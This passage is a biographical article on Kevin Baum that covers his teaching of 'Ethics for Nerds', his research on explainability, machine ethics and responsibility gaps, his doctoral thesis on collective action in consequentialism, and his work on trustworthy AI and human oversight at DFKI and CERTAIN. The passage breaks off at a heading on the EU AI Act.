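# Kevin Baum: career from Saarland University to DFKI and CERTAIN

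## Studies, teaching and explainability research at Saarland University, to 2022

Kevin Baum is a German philosopher and computer scientist. He heads the research group Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME) at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and is on the executive board of the Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN). He has been a research associate in Oxford since June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Kevin Baum* profile.

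Much of his research starts from explainability, the degree to which people can find out how and why a system reached its output. Baum and Steffen (2025), in *Let’s Talk AI with Kevin Baum*, distinguish this from justification. If a program rejects a loan application, the explanation may be that the applicant's short employment history counted most against her. The explanation doesn't establish that this was a good reason to reject her, but it helps people decide whether it was.

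Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose own decisions respect moral requirements. One problem, for example, is how to program a hospital robot that is low on power so that it doesn't drive off to its charger while the patient in front of it needs resuscitation. A responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used in 2004, exists when a machine's output causes harm and no one can properly be held responsible. An example is a self-driving car killing a pedestrian when nobody at the carmaker, the sensor supplier or the fleet operator could have foreseen it.

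### Degrees and post

Baum studied computer science and philosophy at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. His CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science with a minor in mathematics (2011), a master's in computer science (2013) and a master's in philosophy (2014). None of his three theses there dealt with ethics. Both computer science theses were about compression by diffusion, which stores only a small share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the rest by letting the stored values spread into the gaps, much as heat spreads through metal. The bachelor's thesis was about which pixels to store, and the master's thesis applied the method to video, using graphics processors for the calculation.

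The philosophy thesis was about singular terms (names and descriptions that pick out one thing) in reports of what people believe or want. Someone may believe that the morning star is a planet but deny that the evening star is, although both names refer to Venus, so one name cannot simply replace the other in a report of that person's beliefs.

In February 2015 Baum became a research assistant and lecturer in both Holger Hermanns's computer science group for dependable systems and software and the chair for practical philosophy of Ulla Wessels and Christoph Fehige. He worked in both until December 2022, while also working on a philosophy doctorate about collective action, which he completed at TU Dortmund in 2024. His seminars for the philosophy department ranged from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* to transhumanism and the morality of algorithms, and he also taught at the Bucerius Law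 School in Hamburg and the University of the Arts in Berlin. An early paper of his own, from 2016, was about software doping, the practice of hiding functions in a product's software that work against its users or the public, as in the Volkswagen diesel affair.

### Ethics for Nerds

The course for which Saarbrücken students know Baum began with a large grant proposal that Hermanns was helping to prepare. Very late in the process, Hermanns found that one of the proposal's main application studies would be the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects". It remained unclear whether this meant clearing debris or shooting down satellites. Hermanns told Prußky, in *Ethics for Nerds*, an article for the Volkswagen Foundation, that he asked his colleagues for their views and that the course grew out of this. Baum recalls that Hermanns motivated him to start it in 2015. That summer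 the two taught it as a proseminar, a small introductory class, and a year later they turned it into a lecture, which is why some accounts date the course from 2016. It stayed an elective, and professors paid for it out of their own chairs' funds. Hermanns's group designed the programming tasks, while the philosophers, mainly Baum, taught the moral philosophy and the theory of argument.

Sarah Sterz first attended the course as a student. She had a bachelor's degree in computer science and went on to a master's in philosophy, and Baum's CV lists her as a co-teacher from the summer of 2019. In *Ethics for Nerds*, Baum and Sterz (2022) explain why they think such a course is necessary. They argue, partly on consequentialist grounds, that students who learn to recognise moral problems will make better decisions in jobs that affect a great many people. They also appeal to the epistemic condition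 of responsibility, which requires that a person be able to assess the possible consequences of her action. A programmer who never learned to see the harm in a design may bear less responsibility for it, so teaching her to see it also makes her answerable. They add that applying the professional codes of computing associations requires moral judgement.

The lecture usually has four parts. Students first learn the main moral theories (consequentialism, the duty-based theories of Kant and Scanlon, and virtue ethics). They then learn formal argumentation, which means writing out an argument as a table of premises and inferences and reading an opponent's argument in its strongest form. In the third part they apply both to surveillance, machine learning and filter algorithms, and the fourth covers robot ethics and superintelligence. For the term paper, students defend a position against objections,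 and the lecturers mark the quality of the argument regardless of the position. The course also includes "Nerd Nights", which are informal evenings with pizza.

Baum and Sterz found that original philosophical texts did little for computer scientists and that exercises helped more. They think a philosopher who knows some computer science is better suited to teach the course than a computer scientist who knows a little philosophy. Their evidence is six years of teaching several hundred students a year, along with good student evaluations. This supports the claim that the course works in the classroom. Its most ambitious aim is that graduates can still handle moral problems many years later without further study, and only a follow-up of former students could test that.

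The course won two awards from the Stifterverband, a donors' association for German science. The association names a *Hochschulperle* ("university pearl") every month, and the public then votes for the pearl of the year. "Ethics for Nerds" was the pearl for January 2019. Baum's CV lists the annual award under 2020, whereas DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre* lists it as the 2019 pearl. Both are right, because the vote takes place early in the following year, according to MWFK (2019), a press release from Brandenburg's science ministry. On 31 January 2020, Sterz (2020), in *Hochschulperle and Evaluation*, thanked the students for their votes.

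People voted for the 2019 "Hochschulperle" by text message over 24 hours. The Saarbrücken lecture "Ethics for Nerds" was tied with "Game of TUK", a project at the technical university in Kaiserslautern, when the display failed a few hours before the end. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture “Ethics for Nerds” at Saarland University wins “Hochschulperle” 2019*, the Stifterverband blamed the failure on a record turnout of 6,756 votes, declared both projects winners and gave each 2,000 euros.

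### Explainable Intelligent Systems

From 2018, both halves of Baum's post were part of Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), an interdisciplinary project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. Its researchers studied whether methods for explaining AI outputs achieve what people expect of them, such as fairer systems, justified trust and responsible decisions.

The team page of Explainable Intelligent Systems shows which disciplines its members covered. Lena Kästner, who leads the project and is now a professor in Bayreuth, has a background in cognitive science and works on scientific explanation. Eva Schmidt, now in Dortmund, covered epistemology and the theory of reasons for action, Wessels covered ethics, and Hermanns covered computer science. Markus Langer, an industrial psychologist, studies how people react to automated decisions in fields such as personnel selection. The lawyers Georg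 Borges and Andreas Sesing covered the law of autonomous systems and data protection. Baum, Sterz and Timo Speith are listed under both philosophy and computer science.

At first, Baum told Steffen, the researchers looked for a single question that would appeal to every discipline, but they found that words like "accountability" and "trustworthiness" meant different things to each. They learned to agree on a vocabulary before formulating the question. Each discipline then worked on the question separately before they combined the results. A 2021 paper by Langer, Daniel Oster, Speith, Baum and others applied this approach to explainability. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, researchers justified explanation methods by the needs of users, regulators and people affected, but it often remained unclear how the methods were supposed to meet those needs.

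### Why machine ethics and explainability need each other

In 2017, before EIS began, Baum, Maximilian Köhl and Schmidt argued that a trustworthy system must do its task for permissible reasons and be able to give those reasons accurately and understandably. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) discusses how such a system might be structured internally. The three presented the paper at a workshop in Thessaloniki in April 2018.

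They begin with a toy hospital, where a care robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms and uses battery power on every trip along the corridors. Patients can send requests for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot receives each request without its priority, because patients who could state a priority would be tempted to call everything urgent. It has only probabilities for what each request may involve, and it can either answer or recharge.

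The standard way to program such a choice is to maximise expected utility. For each option φ, given the available information θ, the software computes

EU(φ | θ) = Σ Outcome(θ, φ, ω) · U(ω),

where the sum runs over all possible resulting states ω, Outcome is the probability of reaching a state and U is its value. The option with the highest total wins.

Suppose the robot is now beside a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to help, but not enough to reach the charger afterwards, and other patients will very probably need resuscitation later. One can easily choose numbers that favour recharging over helping. Some ethicists would still say that leaving the patient is wrong. Baum and colleagues add that even those who disagree should hesitate to build such a robot, because nobody who had seen it leave a dying patient would trust it again.

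They propose applying moral principles before the software calculates utility. They treat a moral principle as a function that takes a state of the world and returns the options it permits. Principles are ranked, and the highest-ranking ones that apply determine which options remain. The software then maximises utility among those options. In the hospital, an urgent request leaves "answer" as the only option, a trivial request that would strand the robot leaves only "recharge", and in all other cases both stay open.

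The filter depends on facts the robot lacks, since patients don't indicate in their messages whether a request is urgent. Even a robot that follows flawless principles will sometimes do the wrong thing when its information is incomplete. Explainability matters here because onlookers who see only the result can't tell bad luck from bad design without knowing the robot's reasons.

Baum and colleagues propose using one process to produce both a decision and the reasons for it. The software considers every situation compatible with its information and, for each principle that applies, builds an argument that the principle permits certain options in that situation. The strength of each argument depends on how probable the situation is and how much the principle matters. The software weighs the arguments, decides, and stores the whole argument graph so that a person can later see why it acted.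 Machine ethics thus provides the reasons used in explanations, which give people grounds to trust a moral machine that will sometimes err.

The robot's decision depends on the weights given to its principles. If strength is simply probability times importance, the battery is low, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a request is a resuscitation, then weights of 100 for saving a life and 1 for saving power give answering a score of 10 and recharging 0.9, so the robot answers. If saving a life has a weight of only 5, answering scores 0.5 and the robot recharges. The framework leaves its designers to choose the weights and decide whether many minor principles may together outweigh a major one. The number of cases also grows quickly, with twenty unknown yes-or-no facts producing more than a million. Baum and colleagues concede that when a machine-learning model makes the decision, arguments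 reconstructed afterwards may not be the true grounds of the output.

Speith developed the programme further in his Saarland doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith 2023). He has since also written about the risks of machine ethics, including that it could undermine human autonomy.

### Herbert, April and the human in the loop

In the 2018 framework the machine makes the decision. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Susanne Mantel (a philosopher at Saarland University), Schmidt and Speith argue instead that, at least when the stakes are high, a person should often decide, with the machine as adviser, and that this person needs the machine's reasons.

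In their running example, April, a Black woman, applies for a management position that Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill. If Herbert rejects her because of her race and gender, he is to blame and can face legal action. But if his company leaves the whole selection to an automated system, the system might rank April last, perhaps because of a proxy for race such as her university or postcode. She would still lose the job, but no person would have rejected her.

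The four give two arguments for why this matters. The first is that people who can expect blame will take more care. The experiments they cite for this, by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, are about people who punish free riders in a group, which is quite different from an office where the easiest defence is that the software recommended the decision. The second argument, from justice, seems stronger. It compares April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who is simply unfortunate and has nobody to blame. April was harmed by a system that people built, bought and switched on, and it seems wrong that she should have no more claim to an apology than Berta.

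Baum and colleagues accept that the developers, or the manager who bought the system, are sometimes responsible. But so many people are involved that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the harm. The bias may also have been unforeseeable, because developers often have no data on protected characteristics to test against, and the overall statistics can show no bias even when the system treats people with a particular combination of traits badly. The system may even be the least biased that anyone could have built, in which case its makers did nothing wrong, although April was still treated unfairly.

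So Herbert goes back into the process as a human in the loop, who makes the decision after the system gives a recommendation. That makes him only a candidate for responsibility, because of the same epistemic condition that Baum and Sterz use to justify their lectures. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault in the wiring is not directly responsible for the death. Herbert is in a similar position because he sees only a ranking. He may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, since he had no way of knowing he was doing so.

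The kind of explanation matters most when Herbert and the system disagree. If he thinks April is the best applicant, a bare score doesn't tell him whether the system has picked up something he missed or made a mistake. If he learns that her postcode lowered her score, he can see that this is no reason to reject her. If the reason was a missing licence that the job requires, he may have to change his mind. Either way, he now understands what he is deciding, and April can hold him responsible for the decision. The kind of explanation also matters when the system has half of the relevant information and the human has the other half, and only someone with both can see that the recommendation is terrible.

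The authors acknowledge limits to this claim. A driver cannot take over from a self-driving car, let alone study its reasons, in the half-second before a crash, and if such cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, it may be right to accept the gap. It may also be right to accept it for film recommendations, where little is at stake, but the authors make no such allowance for lethal autonomous weapons.

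Critics can object that April may not need someone to blame. It may be enough that somebody is *answerable* in the philosopher David Shoemaker's sense, which means being able to give the reasons for the decision and to regret it if they were bad. Baum and colleagues reply that an explanation would help, but that a victim of discrimination may fittingly feel resentment and call for sanctions, which answerability alone does not provide. They admit that the point is debatable. If the critics are right, the case for blaming Herbert weakens, but the case for reason-giving systems survives and may even be easier to make, since answerability consists in giving reasons.

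Buddeberg (2026) raises a broader objection in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She thinks the debate about AI concentrates on who authored an action and who is liable for it, and to some extent on the duty to justify it. She argues instead for a responsibility that many people share. The 2022 argument leaves some room for this, because it allows blame for companies that could and should have done more, but it still focuses mainly on one individual.

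Another question is whether software has reasons to give. In a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use such systems because they work so well. Herbert still faces a more practical worry, about accuracy, which Baum had raised in 2017. If the stated reasons are a plausible story and the decision was really based on the postcode, he will take responsibility for a decision he has misunderstood.

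### Public service

From 2020 to 2022 Baum served as permanent expert on digital ethics for the Saarland state parliament's *Enquête* commission on digitalisation, which examined the state's digital development and the measures open to it. At the university he was a member and deputy chairman of the commission for the ethics of security-relevant research until 2022, having joined in 2019 according to his CV or 2020 according to his website. In 2021 he joined the ethical review board of the faculty of mathematics and computer science. From 2018 to 2022 he, Sterz and Speith advised on ethics for a project under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme.

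In 2019 he co-founded Algoright, a non-profit think tank for "good digitalisation" that mainly does science communication and ethical consulting. He also gave public talks on nudging and profiling for the centres for political education, and on digital medicine for the Saarland medical association. He co-wrote a 2019 paper on teaching computer science in primary schools with the Calliope mini, a small programmable board. One of his co-authors was Verena Wolf, whose new department at DFKI he joined when he left the university at the end of 2022.

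## The doctorate at TU Dortmund on collective action, completed in 2024

Baum had studied and taught at Saarland University but earned his doctorate in philosophy at TU Dortmund. According to his CV, he defended his thesis on 22 March 2024 and received the top grade, summa cum laude. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) asks whether people who always do what is right are guaranteed to bring about the best results they could achieve together.

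Eva Schmidt, Baum's colleague in EIS, supervised the doctorate, and Vuko Andrić of Linköping University was the second reviewer, according to TU Dortmund's repository record. The university made a revised version of the thesis free to read online in January 2025. In the acknowledgements, Baum calls Christoph Fehige of Saarland University his long-time supervisor. He also thanks Schmidt and Andrić for their support when he had to change his doctoral plans significantly in the final year.

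### The best act for each, a worse result for both

Baum opens the thesis with a dispute from March 2022, when Germany feared a shortage of Russian gas. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, told citizens that every kilowatt hour they saved would help, and critics replied that one household's heating hardly mattered. Germans together had good reason to use less gas, yet each of them could say that her own share made no difference.

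The dispute poses a difficulty for act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which measures consequences by people's welfare. Hayward (2023) observes in *Doing Our Best* that it is easy to suppose that people who want a better world should each perform the act with the best expected outcome.

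Baum defends a version that he calls maximizing objective act consequentialism. "Maximizing" means that an act is right only if no available alternative has a better result. "Objective" means that the actual consequences count, whatever the agent expected. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One will very probably relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure the patient and one will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. On an objective view, the right act is to give the cure, although she would be reckless to try. Baum leaves open what makes consequences good, so his argument applies to a family of theories.

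In the abstract, which is also on PhilPeople, he describes a more general view that he sees behind this test, namely that morality's core function is to coordinate people's acts without their having to make arrangements. On this view, the right acts are those that together lead to the best world people can bring about. The philosopher Fred Feldman named this idea the principle of moral harmony in 1980, although he argued against it. Jeremy Bentham had thought it close to a tautology that the more consistently people follow the principle of utility, the better things go for humankind.

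A case from Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) casts doubt on this. Allan Gibbard had published a very similar one in 1965, with two men in isolation booths who get either cake or electric shocks. In Regan's version, Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers give each outcome's value for the world as a whole.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
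|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, and the result is 6. If either had pushed alone, the result would have been 0, so not pushing was the best act available to each. Both have therefore done what act consequentialism requires, yet pushing together would have produced 10. Both care only about the total, not their own benefit, and neither is mistaken about the facts.

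Regan concluded that a theory cannot guarantee both the best act by each person and the best result for the group if it only requires people to perform or avoid certain acts. He therefore gave up act consequentialism.

### A gap in the argument

Baum thinks the argument is invalid. The verdict on Whiff assumes that Poof does not push, and the verdict on Poof assumes that Whiff does not. The case therefore supports only the conditional claim that it is right for Whiff not to push *if* Poof does not, and vice versa. But moral harmony concerns people who still have to choose. Whether following a theory would lead them astray depends on which acts are right for them before anyone has acted, and act consequentialism does not determine which acts those are. Regan noticed this early in his book but then went on to assume what the other person does.

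Baum gives a further reason not to treat other people's choices as settled, using the example of two rival scholars, Markus and Caro, who share a birthday and meet at a conference. If both congratulate each other, the mood is excellent. If both stay silent, the mood is strained, and it is just as strained if both are rude. Under the usual method, both act wrongly when they stay silent, because either could have improved the mood by congratulating the other. When both are rude, both act rightly, because any friendlier move by one of them would have made things worse. The method therefore reaches opposite verdicts on acts with equally bad results, which is hard to accept in a theory that judges acts by their results.

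Baum admits that finding the flaw in Regan's argument does not rescue act consequentialism. If other people's choices are still open, the theory often cannot determine what anyone should do. The logician Arthur Prior had described a similar dilemma in 1956. If determinism is true, the act a person performs is the only one she could have performed, and so trivially the best. If determinism is false, her act has no definite total of consequences, because these also depend on free choices that people have yet to make. Baum starts from the second side of the dilemma, holding that moral assessment should treat choices as open even if determinism turns out to be true.

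### The choice an act leaves to others

Baum's solution is to change what counts as a consequence. Even if the final result is still open when Whiff acts, his act makes a definite difference because it changes the choice Poof faces. If Whiff pushes, Poof can choose between 10 and 0, and if Whiff does not push, Poof can choose between 0 and 6. Baum calls these remaining choices intermediate outcomes and counts them as consequences of Whiff's act. Game theorists already treat a move as selecting the game that remains for the other players. With more than two people, one repeats the step until only the last person's ordinary choice is left.

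The test of rightness then requires a way to compare the remaining choices. Adding up the possible results favours pushing, by 10 to 6, and so does comparing the best results. Comparing the worst results gives a tie at 0.

Changing the numbers slightly shows how each method can fail. Suppose the result is −10 when Whiff alone pushes and still 0 when Poof alone does. For Whiff, the possible results of pushing add up to 0 and those of not pushing to 6, so he should not push. For Poof, the totals are 10 and −4, so he should. If both follow this advice, they end up with 0, although both 10 and 6 were possible. Comparing the best results avoids this mistake but fails when the pair gets 10 only if *exactly one* of them pushes, and otherwise 0. Pushing and not pushing then have the same best result, so the method allows each person to do either, and they may well end up with 0.

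Baum compared several such methods on a set of test cases and chose one based on mixed strategies. In game theory, a mixed strategy gives each option a probability instead of selecting one. In the case where exactly one of the two must push, they have an even chance of getting 10 if each tosses a coin. Baum calls the resulting theory multi-agent consequentialism. The evaluation of an act still depends only on its consequences, but these now include the choices left to other people.

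Some acts are wrong under the theory but not under the usual method. In an example from David Killoren and Bekka Williams, Moe and Larry have promised to carry a piano upstairs by noon. The job takes two people half an hour, and at 11:29 both are lying on the couch. Neither can keep the promise alone, so neither seems to be to blame. On Baum's account, both act wrongly if they decide at the same moment to stay there. If one decides first, he acts wrongly because he leaves the other with only bad options. Killoren and Williams use the example to show that duty-based theories face the problem too. Baum claims that consequentialism now handles it better than those theories do.

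Baum defends only a weaker form of moral harmony, which he calls "reasonable" moral harmony. When exactly one person must push, Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so whatever is right for one is right for the other, and a verdict that applies to both cannot guarantee success. Baum concludes that the traditional principle is too demanding for an objective theory. His answer to his opening question is therefore no in some important cases, but he denies that this refutes act consequentialism.

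### If the other person will not cooperate

A standard objection to any such theory is that it recommends acts that are best only if others cooperate. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff lowers the value of the outcome from 6 to 0 by pushing, and it seems odd for a consequentialist to call that the right act.

Baum can reply that it depends on whether Poof has already acted. Once Poof has acted, his act is one of the facts, and Whiff faces an ordinary choice between 0 and 6, so not pushing is right. Before that, nothing about Poof's choice is settled, and treating it as settled would repeat the mistake in Regan's argument.

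This works well when Poof has already acted, but less well when he has not and Whiff has strong evidence about what he will do. If Whiff is 90 per cent sure that Poof will not push, pushing has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and not pushing has one of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Pushing has the higher expected value only when the chance that Poof pushes is above 37.5 per cent. On an objective theory, this calculation need not determine the right act, just as the doctor's right act can be to give a drug she cannot identify. But then the right act may be one that a sensible person would avoid, and Whiff still needs advice about what to do.

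Baum sees this difficulty and plans, among other things, to work on rules that accept a worse result in the ideal case, where everyone acts rightly, in return for better results in more likely cases. He also wants to adapt theories based on expected consequences to fit his account, including for artificial agents, as a basis for research in machine ethics.

The problem can arise for one person alone. In a well-known example by Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but would keep putting it off if he accepted. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and did not. Baum thinks anyone who adopts a solution for groups needs a matching one for individuals. He leaves the details open, because a person's later choices are tied to his earlier ones more closely than to a stranger's.

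The solution also covers fewer cases than the opening example suggests. Baum excludes cases in which each contribution is supposed to be too small to matter but all of them together do great harm. In an example by Jonathan Glover, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls, so that nobody misses any single bean but every bowl ends up empty. Baum doubts that such cases are coherent, since harmless acts could hardly add up to a harm. If he is right, some of the thefts must make a difference, and ordinary act consequentialism can condemn those. But if such cases are possible, his theory does not yet cover them, and they may well include heating and short car trips.

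### From a 2015 seminar to the published thesis

Baum had been working on the question for about a decade. In the summer of 2015 he taught a seminar in Saarbrücken whose title translates as "But it makes no difference! Or: What if everyone did that?" The philosopher C. D. Broad had examined the second question in 1916, using the example of walkers who pluck ears of corn from a field. One walker does no harm, though a million would ruin the field. Broad saw no reason to condemn one walker for what a million would do, and Baum agrees in his thesis that merely imagined consequences cannot make an actual act wrong.

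That September, at the Osnabrück congress of the German-speaking Society for Analytical Philosophy, he and Schmidt presented a poster on Shelly Kagan's solution to the problem. Kagan had argued that an act that will probably change nothing can still be wrong because it has a small chance of triggering a large harm. According to the poster's title, a hidden assumption undermines his approach.

In July 2017 Baum visited the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy at Stephan Hartmann's invitation and gave a talk called "Obligation Overboard? Decision-Theoretic Objective Consequentialism to the Rescue". Its title already combined decision theory with objective consequentialism, as his thesis later did. He taught another seminar on collective action the following winter. In September 2018 he and Schmidt spoke at the society's next congress, in Cologne, about a conflict between moral harmony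 and supervenience. Supervenience is the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It rules out separate verdicts for Whiff and Poof when exactly one of them must push. In January 2021 Baum gave a paper at Humboldt University in Berlin called "New Ground for Consequentialism", which is almost the heading of the part of the thesis that introduces intermediate outcomes.

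For two years he also tried to prove his claims in a formal logic of action and wrote nearly 250 pages. He left these pages out of the dissertation because a proof within a formal system would not by itself show that the system describes morality correctly.

A shorter German treatment, "Utilitarismus und das Problem kollektiven Handelns", appeared in 2025 in the *Handbuch Utilitarismus*, which Andrić edited with Bernward Gesang. Baum begins the abstract by observing that each of us is only one among many, so what a person can achieve usually depends on what others do. He writes that this seems trivial but threatens basic convictions of utilitarianism.

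Explainable Intelligent Systems' team page, *Philosophy*, describes a second doctoral project, in computer science, on the connection between machine explainability and machine ethics. Later profiles, such as the one in *Team Profiles* from the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg's technical university, list only the doctorate in philosophy.

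## DFKI and the leadership of CERTAIN, 2023–2024

Baum moved to DFKI in January 2023 and stayed on the same campus. DFKI has existed since 1988 and has sites in several German cities. It is a non-profit public-private partnership with 29 research areas, according to Hannover Messe's *Human Centric AI*. Its researchers do basic research with applications in mind and turn the results into prototypes and patentable products.

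### Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling

The department he joined, Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling (NMM), started work on 1 January 2023 under Verena Wolf, who is also a professor of computer science at the university. Baum became its deputy head, and DFKI says he played a crucial part in setting it up.

The department combines mechanistic models with neural networks. A mechanistic model describes mathematically how researchers think measurable quantities affect one another, for example when chemicals react in a cell. It is easy to interpret but often relies on strong simplifying assumptions. A neural network learns patterns from examples without such assumptions, but it needs a great many examples, and what it has learned is hard to interpret.

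In DFKI's *Neuro-mechanistic modeling combines data-driven models with domain knowledge*, an interview with Wolf and DFKI's chief executive Antonio Krüger, Wolf uses the search for new drugs as an example. Chemists already know a lot about compounds and molecules, and a hybrid model can contain this knowledge as explicit rules, so a network does not have to relearn it from scarce and expensive data. Wolf had also worked on an AI that controls production in a car plant. She admits that she and her colleagues had mostly combined the two kinds of model in very simple ways, and that it is difficult to find the best combination for a given task.

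Hybrid models suit Baum's interest in explainability because people can inspect at least their explicit part. In 2023 he, Wolf and two colleagues published a case study on what explainable AI has to provide in smart production. That summer he and Wolf taught a seminar, "AI for the Social Good", with Sterz and others.

### CERTAIN and its guarantees

DFKI presented CERTAIN on 19 September 2023, at the first "Trusted-AI Day" in the university's auditorium. The founding director was Philipp Slusallek, the executive director of DFKI in Saarbrücken. CERTAIN is a consortium that is legally part of DFKI but includes outside partners, among them Saarland University, Fraunhofer, the Max Planck institutes' network on campus, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French research institute IRT SystemX. According to CERTAIN's *Who we are*, the EU's regional development fund and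 Saarland's economics ministry pay for the project behind it, toCERTAIN. Idiap's *CERTAIN* is a separate EU project that began in 2025.

According to *CERTAIN*, DFKI's press release for the launch, the centre's researchers want to develop technology that can guarantee that an AI system does exactly what its designers intended. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* lists four routes to such guarantees. Developers can build reliability into a system from the outset, test it under many conditions, use visualisation and analysis to find out how it works, or let human feedback correct it while it learns. These routes give different degrees of assurance. A test shows that a system worked in the cases tried, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions.

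Researchers on VeryHuman, another DFKI project, use proofs in teaching a humanoid robot to walk. The robot cannot learn by trying out millions of movements, because its body has physical limits and some attempts would be dangerous. The researchers therefore combine simulations with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, to create an abstract model of walking. They use this model to prove that the robot will move safely and stably. DFKI suggests that such proofs could one day lead to a seal for robots, similar to the one issued by TÜV, Germany's technical inspection service. But the proof applies only to conditions covered by the model, so the robot may still fall if a floor is more slippery than the model allows.

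In certification, an independent body checks a system against agreed criteria and, if the system passes, issues a certificate that buyers and users can rely on. This is hardest when people disagree about the criteria. Engineers can define fairly precisely what it means for a robot to fall over, but people do not agree on what makes a hiring system fair. At the launch, Slusallek said that people can only discuss the ethics of AI meaningfully on the basis of guarantees. For a hiring system, the order seems to be reversed, since somebody has to decide what counts as fair before anyone can guarantee fairness.

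Baum took over the management of CERTAIN on 1 December 2023, a few months before he defended his doctoral thesis. He said he wanted to make CERTAIN a central place for application-oriented research that benefits society, and to build local, regional and European networks. On the centre's website he said that people want AI models to have many properties besides accuracy, but that researchers didn't yet understand well which of these are compatible. He wanted the centre to help clarify this, including how to justify a choice when a system can't have them all. In spring 2024 he was working with colleagues there on how to measure and certify the properties that make up what people call "trustworthy AI".

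Much of the centre's other work in this period was bringing people together. It held a second Trusted-AI Day in Saarbrücken, and Baum, Schmidt, Langer and two others ran a track on responsible and trusted AI at the AISoLA conference in Crete in autumn 2024. By June 2025 the centre was also developing training on the EU AI Act for people who build, run or assess AI systems, according to CERTAIN's *A Center for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This work can help prepare for certification, but a certificate is of little use without standards that other organisations accept.

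### RAIME

Baum's research group RAIME is part of NMM. It probably started after April 2024, because his CV from that spring lists his other two posts at DFKI but not his role in RAIME.

According to DFKI's *Research Group Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME)*, the group's central question is how to make decisions about AI when no standard of correctness is universally accepted. Suppose a bank can make its lending software treat two groups of applicants more equally, but only by accepting more defaults. The bank has to decide even though moral theories differ on how much equal treatment is worth.

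Baum and his group propose stating and weighing the facts that count for or against each option, which are called normative reasons. The extra defaults are a reason against changing the software, and the unequal treatment is a reason for it. The bank may still decide wrongly, but anyone who disagrees can see which reason it overlooked or underrated, and the bank can reconsider when it learns something new. Baum thinks that the "right" decision is often out of reach, but that careful weighing can find solutions that fit our values better than others do.

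The uncertainty remains, because two people can accept the same reasons but give them different weights. The hospital robot's behaviour in Baum's 2018 framework depended on such weights. Writing down their reasons at least lets people know what they disagree about.

The group also studies decisions that machines make themselves. Its researchers apply NMM's hybrid approach to ethics by combining moral principles that people write down with behaviour that a system learns from data. Baum had already begun this work with Lisa Dargasz. They were due to speak at a conference in Greifswald in July 2024 on how to make reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, responsive to reasons.

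DFKI adds that humans are to remain the ultimate decision-makers. In machine ethics, a machine with moral principles is supposed to make some decisions well by itself. That is compatible with human control as long as people supervise the machine and are actually able to correct it.

### When human oversight is effective

Baum had already worked on this question with six colleagues from computer science, psychology and law. They presented an early version of their paper at AISoLA in October 2023 and published the full version at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. Because the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks, the paper defines it as effective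 when the supervisor is in a position to reduce them.

One of their examples is an AI tool that assesses university applications and makes recommendations to the admissions committee. A supervisor meant to prevent unfair decisions has to meet four conditions.

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference. It may be enough that she can override or disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. If the committee ignores her by default, she only seems to have this power.
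- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation. If the tool marks down applicants from certain schools, she has to notice this, understand why it may be unfair and know what she can do about it. She doesn't need to know everything about the software.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. If she has to check hundreds of nearly identical files and her mind wanders, as most people's would, she lacks self-control in this sense even though the override button works.
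- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests. A racist supervisor could meet the other conditions and use her position to reject people of colour whom the tool had ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for their actions. They therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This builds on the 2022 argument about Herbert and April, because the knowledge that makes Herbert responsible also helps him prevent the discrimination.

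But the 2024 paper also reveals a problem with Herbert's position. A manager who has to find the best candidates and also prevent unfairness has conflicting roles if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable. A company might do better to make someone else responsible for preventing unfairness.

Sterz and colleagues discuss sixteen factors that help or hinder supervisors, some of which have unwanted side effects. The more reliably a system works, the more sensible it is for the supervisor to turn to other tasks, and the more easily she misses a rare error. Holding her accountable may keep her attentive, but if she has to file a report whenever she overrides the software, she may let a bad recommendation stand. Showing her the recommendation only after she has formed her own opinion can help, as can software that identifies the clearly fair cases so that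 she has fewer to review. For the software, they cite a 2024 article on software doping by Sebastian Biewer, Baum and others, so the topic of Baum's 2016 paper had become useful for oversight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

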